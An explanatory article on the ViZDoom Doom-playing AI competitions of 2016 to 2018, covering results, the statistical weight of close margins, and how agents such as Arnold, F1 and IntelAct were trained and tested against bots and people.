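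But Arnold lost Track 2 by 92 frags. Agents revived instantly, so dying set them back little, and a reckless agent that killed often could beat a careful one.

The organisers changed two rules in 2017. They disabled crouching because a team could gain an enormous advantage by hard-coding a single key press. They added that learning to crouch effectively would arguably be an achievement for an agent, but that Arnold had not learned to do so by itself. They also made dead agents wait ten seconds before returning, to reward survival and to limit the frags that strong agents could collect from weak ones.

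A new version of Arnold, Arnold4, won Track 2 that year, but it died 220 times, and its ratio of frags to deaths fell from 32.8 to 1.25. Crouching can't account for the whole drop, because the 2017 maps were smaller, the opponents were better, and some of them could aim vertically. Still, the earlier ratio mostly reflected a weakness that all of Arnold's opponents shared.

### The 2017 edition

ViZDoom could now handle 16 players, so all the finalists fit in one game. Each track had ten matches of ten minutes. For Track 2, the organisers drew five maps at random from the 88 in highly rated packs made by Doom players. Teams had to pass an elimination round, which kept out agents like Ivomi. The 2016 winners, F1 and IntelAct, played again as baselines, and teams could train or test against them beforehand.

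The organisers extended the engine to record how the agents behaved. The measures included shooting precision, the share of an agent's attacks that damaged an enemy, and detection precision, the share of attacks it made while another player was visible to it.

| Track | Agent | Frags | Deaths | Suicides | Shooting precision | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marvin | 248 | 213 | 67 | 23.5% | 51.6% |
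| 1 | Arnold2 | 245 | 291 | 69 | 32.8% | 64.3% |
| 1 | Axon | 215 | 278 | 37 | 27.3% | 47.9% |
| 1 | TBoy | 198 | 330 | 31 | 13.9% | 35.4% |
| 1 | F1 (2016 winner) | 164 | 290 | 15 | 29.5% | 49.8% |
| 1 | YanShi | 158 | 273 | 88 | 22.6% | 41.3% |
| 1 | DoomNet | 139 | 280 | 40 | 29.7% | 63.8% |
| 1 | Turmio | 132 | 280 | 77 | 27.8% | 56.5% |
| 1 | AlphaDoom | 109 | 281 | 30 | 17.5% | 53.2% |
| 2 | Arnold4 | 275 | 220 | 0 | 31.3% | 55.2% |
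| 2 | YanShi | 273 | 186 | 2 | 26.3% | 76.4% |
| 2 | IntelAct (2016 winner) | 221 | 247 | 20 | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| 2 | Marvin | 193 | 195 | 23 | 18.0% | 41.1% |
| 2 | Turmio | 164 | 200 | 17 | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| 2 | TBoy | 139 | 240 | 7 | 13.6% | 45.2% |
| 2 | DoomNet | 62 | 221 | 22 | 9.5% | 40.4% |

F1 averaged 51 frags per match in 2016 and 16 in 2017. The drop is probably due mainly to the ten-second wait and the lack of weak opponents, so frag totals can't be compared between the two years. The 2017 agents can still be ranked against each other. F1 fell to fifth place, 84 frags behind Marvin, and IntelAct fell to third. Wydmuch and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents had improved in a year.

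### Margins of two and three frags

Both tracks had very close finishes in 2017: three frags between Marvin and Arnold2, two between Arnold4 and YanShi. Luck plays a part in any frag total, for example in who comes round a corner first. A simple way to estimate its size is to treat kills and suicides as random events that happen at a steady average rate. A count of N such events typically varies by about √N from one tournament to the next. For the gap between two agents, with K kills and S suicides each, this gives

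typical variation ≈ √(K₁ + S₁ + K₂ + S₂)

Marvin had 315 kills and 67 suicides, and Arnold2 had 314 and 69. These counts sum to 765, so the gap between the two agents would vary by about √765 ≈ 28 frags across repeats of the competition, nine times the actual margin of three. If Marvin was three frags better on average, Arnold2 would still finish ahead in about 46 of 100 repeats. For Arnold4 and YanShi, the variation is √552 ≈ 23 frags against a margin of two, so neither result shows which agent was better.

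The same estimate supports F1's win in 2016, when the margin of 146 frags was four times the typical variation of 36. Arnold and Clyde were only 20 frags apart, less than the typical variation of 35, so the estimate does not show which was better. Wydmuch and colleagues also doubted that the two would finish in the same order again.

The estimate assumes that each kill is independent of the last, that the rate is constant, and that one agent's total doesn't affect another's. None of these assumptions is strictly true, since agents compete for the same victims, and in 2017 a victim was out of play for ten seconds. As a rough check against individual matches from 2016, the same method gives a standard deviation of 7 to 8 frags between matches for the Track 1 scores of F1, Arnold and Clyde. The actual figures were 5.4, 3.6 and 6.7. The estimate was too high, by a factor of two in Arnold's case,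 but even half of 28 is far more than three.

The choice of maps mattered more than this kind of luck on Track 2. YanShi beat Arnold4 by 20, 17 and 5 frags on the first three maps, and Arnold4 won the last two by 28 and 16. Without the fourth map, YanShi would have won the track by 26 frags. Five other maps from the same packs could easily have produced a different winner.

### What the agents did in the matches

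Wydmuch and colleagues note that Marvin didn't stand out for accuracy or for avoiding rockets. Opponents hit it 1,266 times on Track 1, almost twice as often as any other agent, yet it died the least. It picked up 354 medical kits and 272 pieces of armour, while no other agent collected more than 216 kits or 57 pieces.

The new waiting rule made Marvin's strategy worthwhile. If each death meant a full ten-second wait, Arnold2 spent about 48 of the 100 minutes dead and Marvin about 36. Arnold2 made 6.1 kills per minute alive and Marvin 4.9, but Marvin was alive for 13 more minutes. Under the 2016 rules, Arnold2 might well have won. Marvin's strategy also depended on supplies, and it came fourth on Track 2, where there were fewer items to collect.

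Shooting precision alone did not predict rank well. On Track 1, DoomNet had the second-best precision but finished seventh, partly because it fired only 690 times. TBoy missed six out of seven shots but fired 1,901 times and came fourth.

On Track 2, YanShi had an opponent in view for 76% of its attacks, the best figure in the competition, but only 26% of its attacks did damage. Arnold4 fired with nobody in view far more often, yet 31% of its attacks did damage. YanShi seems to have been better at recognising when to shoot, and Arnold4 better at hitting.

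Wydmuch and colleagues say, without giving measurements, that people's detection precision is usually close to 100% because people don't fire when they see no enemy. The measure counts some good shots as mistakes, such as a rocket fired at a doorway just before an opponent steps through it.

Most of the agents' wasted shots were probably not so clever. Some agents fired wildly at walls with particular textures, apparently because they had not seen those textures in training. Wydmuch and colleagues don't name these agents, but Turmio's figures fit the description. On the first map of Track 2, an opponent was in view for only 8% of its 873 attacks, and it made 12 kills. On the fourth map, an opponent was in view for 76% of its attacks, and it made 45 kills. Turmio used a classical detector that searches the image for fixed patterns of light and dark, so one wall texture could plausibly have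 fooled it repeatedly.

Firing at walls also helps explain the suicides, because an agent with a rocket launcher may kill itself if it mistakes a nearby wall for an enemy. Wydmuch and colleagues were disappointed that suicides on Track 1 were about as common in 2017 as in 2016. They also did not see agents aim rockets at an opponent's legs, a standard technique among human players because it makes the blast much more likely to do damage.

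In both years, the agents had little or no memory for opponents. They didn't chase an enemy that left their field of view, and most behaved as if an opponent who disappeared behind a pillar was no longer there. In 2017, they often walked past each other without reacting. The 2016 agents also made no attempt to avoid missiles and rarely sidestepped well, though some agents did so effectively by 2017.

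### Hand-written rules inside learned agents

All the leading agents used reinforcement learning, and nearly all combined it with hand-written rules. F1 had a rule to move faster when it wasn't firing, and IntelAct had one for choosing its weapons. Arnold2 and Arnold4 ran straight ahead whenever they had stood still for about a second. Their developers added this rule after removing the separate navigation network that had kept the first Arnold moving.

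Marvin, by Ben Bell, first learned from recordings of human games. It then trained against the built-in bots with A3C, a reinforcement learning method in which many copies of the agent play at once and pool what they learn. Its network had separate outputs for moving and aiming, including aiming up and down. When the network's confidence in where to aim was low, a hand-written aiming routine took over.

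YanShi went furthest in this direction. Its developers trained one network to find enemies and supplies in the image, using the labels that ViZDoom can supply during training. They combined it with a program that builds a map while the agent moves, a method that searches possible future moves, and written rules for spinning quickly to look around, dodging, and getting out of corners. An aiming routine pointed the gun at whatever the network had found. For the rest, YanShi used the published code of the previous year's winners, F1 on Track 1 and IntelAct on Track 2.

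None of this broke the rules, which restricted what an agent could see but not how it made decisions. However, it limits what the ranking can show about learning methods. Most of the 2017 entries used A3C, and they finished anywhere from first to last. The competition did not replay the matches with first one and then the other of Marvin's human recordings and aiming routine removed, so its results don't show how much each contributed to Marvin's score.

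*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) later tested three such tricks in ViZDoom's single-player Deathmatch scenario: reward shaping, replacing some of the agent's actions with better ones, and splitting the agent into a navigator and a fighter. In the split agent, a fixed rule gives control to the fighter whenever an enemy is on screen. Arnold and TUHO had used much the same split in 2016.

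### The 2018 edition

For the third competition, the organisers moved to an online platform where teams could submit agents repeatedly and follow a public ranking. The deathmatch continued as Track 2, now on ten unknown maps, and crouching still had no effect. AIcrowd counted 152 agents from 33 teams. The organisers took the best three into the final and added three earlier agents for comparison:

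| Agent | Background | Frags |
|---|---|---|
| Marv2in | New, from Marvin's developer | 342 |
| AWM | New, from Tsinghua University and Tencent | 246 |
| CVFighter | New, by Michael Krax | 234 |
| Arnold4 | First in 2017 | 128 |
| YanShi | Second in 2017 | 117 |
| IntelAct | First in 2016 | 95 |

This is the best evidence of progress from the series, because agents from three years played the same matches under the same rules. The newest finished at the top and the oldest at the bottom. Marv2in had the top score on only six of the ten maps, but its lead over AWM was four times the typical variation from luck (leaving out suicides, which the organisers didn't report). The 12-frag gap between AWM and CVFighter is again too small to show which was better. In the table from Poznan University of Technology, Arnold4's scores on the ten maps add up to 129, not 128, but the difference doesn't affect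 these findings.

Track 1 was new and required an agent to finish randomly generated single-player levels, with monsters, acid and doors, as fast as possible. The organisers had argued that such levels are harder than a deathmatch because an agent must also find its way on complex maps. Each level had a limit of five minutes, and dying sent the agent back to the start without resetting the clock. From 204 agents by 51 teams, the organisers chose four for a final on ten levels that they described as easy. On three of the levels, no agent reached the end. The winner, TSAIL, took 25.3 minutes out of a possible 50, and the fourth-placed DoomGai finished only three levels.

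TSAIL had come joint last in the first version of these results, having finished no levels. In *CIG 2018 Re-evaluation of Track 1* (2018), Marek Wydmuch explained that he had run the team's deathmatch agent by mistake. The correct agent did better but still timed out on seven levels because it couldn't leave the starting room. Its developers had hard-coded the way out, assuming the agent would start directly in front of the door. The organisers' recording program joined each game as a second player, which moved the agent slightly to the right and made the routine fail.

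Most of the other agents also had trouble with the starting room. The organisers removed its doors and front wall on six of the levels and reran all four agents, which moved TSAIL from joint last to first. They reasoned that the track was meant to test navigation and exploration. That is reasonable, but opening doors is part of navigating in Doom, and the final ranking applies only to levels where the starting room's doors had been removed.

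### Later uses of the format

Sun, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) used the 2016 Track 1 format in *TLeague* to test self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. They first taught their agent to explore the map with its weapon disabled, then had it fight seven opponents drawn from its 50 most recent versions. It never met F1 or the built-in bots in training.

In five matches with one copy of each agent and six built-in bots, the new agent averaged 34.0 frags and F1 averaged 29.4 (the paper prints 29.0, but its match scores average 29.4). F1 won one of the five. With four copies of each agent and no bots, the best copy of the new agent averaged 33.8 frags and the best copy of F1 averaged 28.0. The new agent was probably better, but five matches per setting is a small sample, and its training used 1,152 processor cores and 32 graphics cards. Sun and colleagues ran the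 matches in synchronous mode for fairness, since all the agents shared one computer, but this removed the time pressure under which F1 had won in 2016.

A more recent benchmark, *ROAR* (2026), restores time pressure by testing large multimodal models in multiplayer shooters under real-time constraints. Softmax's *Vizdoom Deathmatch*, an ongoing online league, uses the ViZDoom name and the eight-player format but a different game. Its agents read a text report every 4.5 seconds and reply with a single order, such as "hunt" or "retreat". A scripted program carries out the order, including the aiming and shooting. Success therefore depends on tactics and hardly at all on the perception and aim that decided the Doom matches.

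### Agents against people

People were probably still better than the agents, as the competitions are reputed to have shown, but the published evidence is thin. Wydmuch and colleagues write that no agent in the 2016 edition came close to human competence. They report that one of them could consistently beat every agent in the 2017 edition by a considerable margin, although it took some effort and focus. They give no scores, number of matches or maps.

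An entrant asked about human opponents in the discussion under Wydmuch's *CIG 2017 Competition Results* (2017). Michał Kempka, one of the organisers, replied that they had done "nothing rigorous" and had only played some one-on-one games to check that the agents made sense. He said he had to concentrate much more than the year before because most of the agents shot at him as soon as he came into view.

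Kempka knew the game and had watched the agents play, so his wins don't show how a beginner would have done. The teams had also built their agents for crowded matches, and one-on-one games may have made it easier to exploit an agent's lack of memory. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* describes the competition agents as approaching human level without quite surpassing it, but its source is the competition paper, so it adds no new evidence.

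In September 2016, however, Carnegie Mellon University had announced that its students' agent, Arnold, outplayed both human players and the built-in bots. This need not contradict the organisers' view if the human players were less experienced or the matches were set up differently. Claims of human-level play are hard to interpret without details of who played, how well they knew the map, and which controls they used.

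In June 2019, a doctoral student posting on the Doomworld forum as sun_stealer (2019) asked for help with a small tournament between people and agents for a research paper. Several experienced players offered to take part. One of them doubted that an agent that couldn't hear the game could ever compete, since good players locate opponents by the sounds of landings, reloads and cries of pain.

ViZDoom uses the original game's networking, in which every player's computer must wait for all the others at each step and nobody can join late. Other forum members warned that this made internet play nearly unusable, and suggested sending the agents to volunteers to run at home. By mid-July, the student's agent was beating the built-in bots in every match, but the discussion includes no report of a match against a person.

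Two later papers came close to such a test. In *Sample Factory* (2020), Petrenko, Huang and colleagues trained agents that also won every match against the built-in bots. They wrote that the agents were not yet at the level of expert players and named hearing as one of the human advantages, but they reported no games against people. In *GAN-Aimbots* (2022), a study of how to detect cheating, people played ViZDoom deathmatches, each against six computer-controlled players. The study recorded how the humans aimed but did not test learned agents.

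Since then, nobody seems to have published a match between people and learned agents under the competition's rules, or reported a human score against Marv2in, the strongest agent of the series. The comparison between people and agents still relies on the organisers' own informal games.

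## How the agents Arnold, F1 and IntelAct were trained

Between them, Arnold, F1 and IntelAct took the first two places on both tracks of the 2016 competition. All three were difficult to train because a deathmatch rewards kills, and an untrained agent acts at random and almost never kills anyone. It has to meet an opponent, turn to face it and fire, often several times. Rockets also travel slowly, so the reward for a rocket kill arrives well after the button press that earned it.

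Standard methods did badly under these conditions. Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot, who built Arnold, report in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their first agent fired constantly so that it would hit any enemy that walked into its line of fire. When they penalized it for using ammunition, it kept firing if the penalty was small and never fired if the penalty was large. *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (Wu and Tian, 2017) describes a similar failure for F1, which did not learn to play sensibly when trained directly on the competition map against eight built-in bots.

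Each team gave its agent more to learn from than kills. Arnold's developers added a second training task, F1's started their agent against weak opponents, and IntelAct's trained a network to predict several quantities instead of one reward. Arnold and F1 both used reward shaping, and according to Wydmuch and colleagues, Arnold also began on maps full of weak enemies.

### Arnold's enemy detector

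Arnold's combat network is a deep recurrent Q-network. Like the Q-learning agent in the launch paper, it estimates the return from each action and picks the highest, but it also has a memory. Instead of Q(s, a), it estimates

Q(oₜ, hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where oₜ is the current image, aₜ is the action and hₜ₋₁ is a set of numbers carried over from the previous decision. A type of recurrent layer called an LSTM updates those numbers each time. In training, the memory starts empty at the beginning of every sampled sequence, so Lample and Chaplot used the first four states only to fill it and adjusted the network on the next five.

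They suspected that the agent fired at random because it could not recognise enemies. They therefore modified the game engine to report, with every training frame, whether an enemy was visible, and gave the network a second output that had to predict this. Predicting something other than reward in order to improve learning is known as an auxiliary task. The network's total error was the usual Q-learning error plus a penalty for wrong predictions:

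penalty = −log p if an enemy is visible, −log(1 − p) if not

where p is the probability the network gives to an enemy being there. With an enemy in view, the penalty is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 2.3 for p = 0.1. The agent gets this feedback on every frame, even if nobody dies for minutes.

Both outputs use the same convolutional layers, so the visual patterns that help detect enemies are also available for choosing actions. This sharing seems essential. When Lample and Chaplot instead used a separate network to detect enemies and fed its predictions into the LSTM, the agent did no better than their original one. Arnold needed the enemy labels, which are privileged information, only during training.

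An ablation, a test in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes, suggests that the auxiliary task helps. After 65 hours of training on the known map, the best ratio of kills to deaths was below 2.0 without enemy prediction and above 4.0 with it. The effect is large, but the comparison shows only training curves, without repeated runs and a measure of spread.

Enemy prediction also saved the developers time. Its accuracy levelled off within hours, while full training took up to a week, so they could reject a bad design early. Accuracy reached 90% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but stayed at 70% without it.

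### A separate network for getting around

Lample and Chaplot found that their single-network agents tended to stay in one area and wait for enemies. They gave Arnold a second, simpler Q-network for navigation, which chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The combat network ran at every decision. If it detected no enemy, or if Arnold was out of ammunition, the navigation network chose the action instead.

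The two networks trained separately with different shaping rewards. The combat network received rewards for kills and for picking up items, and penalties for suicides, lost health and shots fired. The navigation network trained on maps without enemies, with rewards for picking up items and covering distance, and a penalty for stepping on lava. *Arnold* (Chaplot and Lample, 2017), a short demonstration paper, gives training times of about three days for the known map and five for unknown maps, on two graphics cards.

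To test the navigation network, the developers ran Arnold with and without it against built-in bots for 15 minutes per map. The unknown-map agent trained on ten maps with randomised textures, and the developers tested it on those ten and on three new ones. The frags below are calculated from the published averages:

| Maps | Navigation network | Items | Kills | Deaths | Frags | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
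| Known map | No | 14 | 167 | 36 | 152 | 4.64 |
| Known map | Yes | 46 | 138 | 25 | 128 | 5.52 |
| Ten training maps | No | 52.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 | 41.3 | 2.83 |
| Ten training maps | Yes | 92.2 | 66.8 | 14.6 | 63.7 | 4.58 |
| Three new maps | No | 62.3 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 31.7 | 3.12 |
| Three new maps | Yes | 94.7 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 41.7 | 6.94 |

Navigation helped most where the agent started with only a pistol and had to find better weapons. On the known map, it raised the ratio of kills to deaths but lowered the frag total by 24. That map was small and full of bots, so Arnold could find targets without exploring. The drop may be partly luck, since frag totals here typically vary by about 18, according to the estimate used for the competition results. The choice of measure still matters, because Lample and Chaplot judged the navigation network by kills per death, while the competition ranked agents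 by frags.

Arnold did better on the three new maps than on its training maps. The new maps had fewer stairs and changes in height, and Arnold could not look up or down, so the result is not evidence that it generalised unusually well.

### Arnold against 20 people

Lample and Chaplot also compared Arnold with 20 human players on the known map. In the first test, Arnold and each person played separately against ten built-in bots for three minutes. In the second, a person fought Arnold for five minutes.

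| | Human, against bots | Arnold, against bots | Human, in the duel | Arnold, in the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 5.2 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Kills | 12.6 | 27.6 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Deaths | 8.3 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Suicides | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Kills per death | 1.52 | 5.12 | 0.49 | 1.33 |

(Arnold's 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths give a ratio of 5.52, so the printed 5.12 may be a misprint.)

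Carnegie Mellon presumably based its announcement that Arnold outplayed people on these figures. They are good evidence that Arnold beat these 20 players, but the paper's description of the players as "average humans" is vague. Lample and Chaplot thank Carnegie Mellon students for help with testing, so some of the players were probably students. The paper has no information on how often the players had played Doom or whether they could practise on the map, where Arnold had trained for days.

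The number of suicides suggests that many of the human players were unfamiliar with the rocket launcher, since an experienced player would have learned not to fire rockets at nearby walls. In the duel, people killed themselves 3.2 times in five minutes, and without those deaths the result was a much closer 8.0 kills to 5.5. Lample and Chaplot interpret the suicides as a sign that people find it hard to aim accurately in so little time.

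Wu and Tian cite one recorded match between a human and several agents, in which F1 was ahead of the human for about 30 seconds. They present this as a point in F1's favour, but it also means the human led F1 for most of the match.

### F1's actor and critic

F1 learned with a version of A3C, an actor-critic method. The actor is a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s. The critic is a value function, V(s), which estimates the expected return from that situation. In F1, the same network outputs both.

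The agent plays for a while, and the training program then calculates the discounted return Rₜ that followed each decision. It adjusts the actor's weights w_π and the critic's weights w_V by

w_π ← w_π + α (Rₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + β ∇H(π(·|sₜ))

w_V ← w_V − α ∇(Rₜ − V(sₜ))²

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of a small change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it, and α and β set the size of the steps. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 0.3 and the agent fires a rocket. If the actual return is 0.8, the difference is +0.5 and firing becomes more likely in similar situations. If it is 0.1, the difference is −0.2 and firing becomes less likely. The second rule moves the critic's estimate towards the actual return. In practice, Wu and Tian used a variant of the squared error that reacts less strongly to extreme values.

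Comparing the return with the critic's estimate matters in a deathmatch because a return of 0.5 may be excellent for an agent with no ammunition and poor for one standing behind an enemy. The last term in the actor's rule adds the policy's entropy, H, to keep the agent from settling too early on a few actions. H is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and about 1.79 if it chooses evenly among F1's six actions. Wu and Tian found this term critical but not quite enough, so they also had the agent act completely at random in 10% of training frames.

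F1 had no LSTM and took the latest four frames as input, along with an enlarged copy of the middle of each. The enlarged copies greatly improved its aim at distant enemies. F1 trained for several days on two graphics cards, running 255 copies of Doom at once and processing about 3 million batches of 128 examples.

F1's shaping rewards included +1 for a kill and −1 for a death. The agent lost 0.05 for each unit of lost health, so losing 20 units carried the same penalty as dying. It also lost reward for using ammunition and staying in the same place, and gained reward for moving and for picking up medical kits and ammunition. None of these rewards required data about enemies, as Arnold's training did.

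### From slow bots to the competition map

Even with these rewards, F1 needed a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that starts easy and becomes harder. Wu and Tian began on FlatMap, a plain square with four pillars and eight built-in bots, and made the bots stronger in eight levels:

| Level | Bot speed | Bot health | Bot weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 40 | Pistol |
| 1 | 0.2 | 40 | Rocket launcher |
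| 2 | 0.4 | 40 | Rocket launcher |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60 | Rocket launcher |
| 4 | 0.6 | 60 | Rocket launcher |
| 5 | 0.8 | 60 | Rocket launcher |
| 6 | 0.8 | 80 | Rocket launcher |
| 7 | 1.0 | 100 | Rocket launcher |

An unskilled agent can score its first kills against slow, fragile bots and learn from the rewards. F1 then trained on the competition map, where Wu and Tian again varied the bots' strength and doubled their number to 16 so that F1 met enemies more often.

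They also built an adaptive version. Each running copy of Doom drew its level at random, and the odds shifted towards harder levels when the agent scored more than ten frags and towards easier ones when it did worse. An agent trained with plain A3C also learned on FlatMap's hardest level, but the adaptive agent learned faster and scored higher.

The evidence that the curriculum helped on the competition map is less complete. In an internal tournament on that map, an agent trained only on FlatMap averaged 3.6 frags, and one that continued training on the competition map averaged 8.6. But the second agent had extra training on the test map, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum. The failure of plain A3C on that map is better evidence, though Wu and Tian give no score for it.

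They tested other parts of F1 more precisely, over 300 two-minute episodes in each condition:

| Version | Average frags, FlatMap | Average frags, competition map |
|---|---|---|
| Complete F1 | 25.17 | 10.34 |
| Without hand-written movement rules | 22.80 | 8.66 |
| Latest frame repeated four times | 24.62 | 8.50 |
| Four frames in reverse order | 9.89 | 2.39 |

The hand-written rules made F1 turn faster and freed it when it was stuck, for example against a barrel. They added about 1.7 frags on the competition map, so roughly a sixth of its score there came from the rules rather than learning.

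The frame tests show that the finished network relied on motion. When the frames were reversed, so that everything appeared to move backwards, the agent was "totally confused", in Wu and Tian's words. The tests don't show how well an agent trained from the start on single frames would play, since it could have adapted to the missing information.

F1 also learned tactics that nobody had programmed, such as moving sideways while shooting and firing at walls to catch enemies in the explosion. But it rarely picked up ammunition, even when it had none left and despite the shaping reward for doing so. Wu and Tian point out that this mattered little in a deathmatch, because a player who dies returns with a fresh supply.

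### IntelAct predicts what an action will do

IntelAct's developers moved further from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) observed that a Doom player can always see useful numbers on the screen. Health and ammunition change far more often than the frag count, and they change soon after the action that affects them. IntelAct's network learned to predict how each possible action would change ammunition, health and frags, a method its developers called direct future prediction.

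The agent compares actions by a weighted sum of those predicted changes:

score(a) = Σⱼ cⱼ [w₁ Δammoⱼ(a) + w₂ Δhealthⱼ(a) + w₃ Δfragsⱼ(a)]

Here Δ is a predicted change, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on ammunition, health and frags, normally 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The sum covers predictions 8, 16 and 32 decisions ahead, with weights cⱼ of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each decision lasted four tics, so the furthest prediction was 3.66 seconds ahead. The network also predicted changes after 1, 2 and 4 decisions, but the agent did not use these to choose actions.

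IntelAct trains by playing, observing what happens, and reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the outcomes. Its network learns only from what happens within the next few seconds, whereas the network in the launch paper's Q-learning learns partly from its own estimate of future reward. Researchers call IntelAct's approach Monte Carlo training.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. It uses a single future moment and rescaled units:

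| Action | Δammo | Δhealth | Δfrags | Score with weights 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Score with weights 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Turn towards a medical kit | 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The agent shoots with the normal weights, but goes for the health kit if health is given more weight and frags less, without any new training. The real network also takes the weights as an input, because what happens over the next few seconds depends on what the agent will be trying to do.

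Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested this by changing the weights of finished agents. One agent had trained with fixed weights, and two had trained with random weights that changed from episode to episode:

| Weights in the test (ammo, health, frags) | Result measured | Fixed weights in training | Random, 0 to 1 | Random, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Frags | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Frags | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
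| 0, 1, 0 | Final health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| 1, 1, −1 | Final health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The agents trained with random weights did nearly as well as the specialist on the main task and adapted much better to new goals. Only the agent trained with negative weights could stay healthy while avoiding kills.

In the second row, all three agents got fewer frags when frags were their only goal, probably because of the short horizon. Saving ammunition and health leads to kills more than 3.66 seconds later, so an objective that counts only frags doesn't reward it. The fixed-weight agent ended with almost no ammunition and, on average, negative health. The weights on health and ammunition therefore act much like shaping rewards.

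### Four scenarios, and a later rematch

Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared their method with deep Q-learning (DQN) and A3C in four one-minute scenarios. Their "Basic" is a version of Health Gathering, not the room with a single monster, and their "Navigation" is the maze with poison. They built the other two themselves, Battle and Battle 2, which are mazes where monsters attack while the agent looks for supplies. In these two, the agent could combine eight buttons in 256 ways.

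| Method | Basic, final health | Navigation, final health | Battle, frags | Battle 2, frags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 89.1 ± 6.4 | 25.4 ± 7.8 | 1.2 ± 0.8 | 0.4 ± 0.2 |
| A3C | 97.5 ± 0.1 | 59.3 ± 2.0 | 5.6 ± 0.2 | 6.7 ± 2.9 |
| IntelAct's method | 97.7 ± 0.4 | 84.1 ± 0.6 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 16.5 ± 1.1 |

IntelAct's method, A3C and DQN each trained for 50 million decisions, or about 66 days of play. The A3C and DQN agents received the same weighted mix of ammunition, health and frags as their reward. The three methods performed similarly in the easy room, but IntelAct's method scored six times as many frags as A3C in Battle.

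Most of that lead disappeared in a more careful comparison. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt several methods in a common framework and gave every network the health, ammunition and frag numbers along with the image. A3C scored 22.1 frags in Battle and 11.0 in Battle 2. A form of Q-learning that adds up 20 decisions' worth of real rewards before relying on its own estimate scored 32.4 and 16.0, almost level with IntelAct's original results. These agents trained for 60 million decisions, and the scores come from the best saved version of each run, which raises them slightly. But such differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise for A3C. The 2016 scores therefore reflect the particular A3C program more than actor-critic learning in general.

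In the original ablation of IntelAct's method, the full network, which predicted three measurements at several future moments, scored 22.6 frags on Battle mazes with textures absent from training. The score fell to 17.2 when the network predicted all three measurements at only the furthest moment, to 10.3 when it predicted only frags at all moments, and to 5.0 when it predicted only frags at one moment. Dosovitskiy and Koltun concluded that several measurements are a better training signal than a single reward.

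However, Amiranashvili and colleagues then trained a simplified version that predicted one combined reward over several time spans, and it scored 35.9 in Battle and 17.5 in Battle 2. Separate predictions are therefore unnecessary for a high score. The two results are compatible if the benefit came from including health and ammunition in the training signal, since the frags-only agents were trained without them. Changing the agent's goal after training still requires separate predictions.

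The study also included experiments with deliberately rare rewards. In one maze with two medical kits, an agent moving at random found a kit about once in 6,440 decisions, or 12 minutes of play. Monte Carlo training with a limited horizon still worked with rare and delayed rewards, contrary to the usual expectation.

IntelAct's agent came to rely on the wall textures it saw in training. Trained in the normal Battle maze, it scored 33.6 frags there but only 3.9 when the walls had new textures. When trained on 90 versions of the maze with different textures, it scored 22.6 on ten versions it had not seen. Dosovitskiy and Koltun used this kind of varied training for the competition, with a larger network and the harder maze.

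### Ablations and competition ranks

Dosovitskiy and Koltun cite IntelAct's win over Arnold as further support for their method. IntelAct used a simpler model, with no memory and no enemy labels in training, yet scored over 50% more frags. The result shows that an agent without these features could win on unfamiliar maps. But the two entries also differed in their training maps, practice opponents, hand-written rules and network size, so memory and enemy labels may still have been useful.

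The agents were also trained for different goals. Chaplot and Lample say they trained Arnold to maximise kills per death, not frags. They add that constant crouching slowed it down and made enemies harder to follow, so a rule unrelated to either learning method probably lowered Arnold's frag count.

F1 and IntelAct entered different tracks, so these results cannot be used to rank them against each other. F1 won Track 1 clearly, but Arnold's enemy prediction might have improved F1 too, although nobody tested this.

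Ablations measure what one part of an agent contributed, but only under the conditions of the test. All of these ablations used scripted bots or monsters as opponents. Arnold4 won Track 2 in 2017 without the separate navigation network that had done so well in its developers' ablation.

### Ideas that lasted

Later Doom agents also used enemy prediction and division of labour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Doom using Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Papoudakis, Chatzidimitriou and Mitkas, 2018) split the problem into parts and used auxiliary tasks that needed no labels. It reports better play in unknown environments than a leading reinforcement learning algorithm. *Combo-Action* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2019) also trained a shooter agent with auxiliary tasks.

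Arnold's recurrent Q-network is still in use. *Gunner* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) combined it with a deeper image network and a method that builds exploration into the network's weights. The resulting agent outperformed the built-in bots and several older learning algorithms in a deathmatch with eight enemies.

Wydmuch and colleagues describe the 2017 agent Axon as learning in stages, first from human play, then from small tasks such as aiming and navigation, and finally from matches against F1. IntelAct's adjustable goals led to *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019), in which the goal weights adapt instead of staying at values set by a person. In 2020, Petrenko and colleagues used IntelAct's two battle scenarios, with its method as a baseline.

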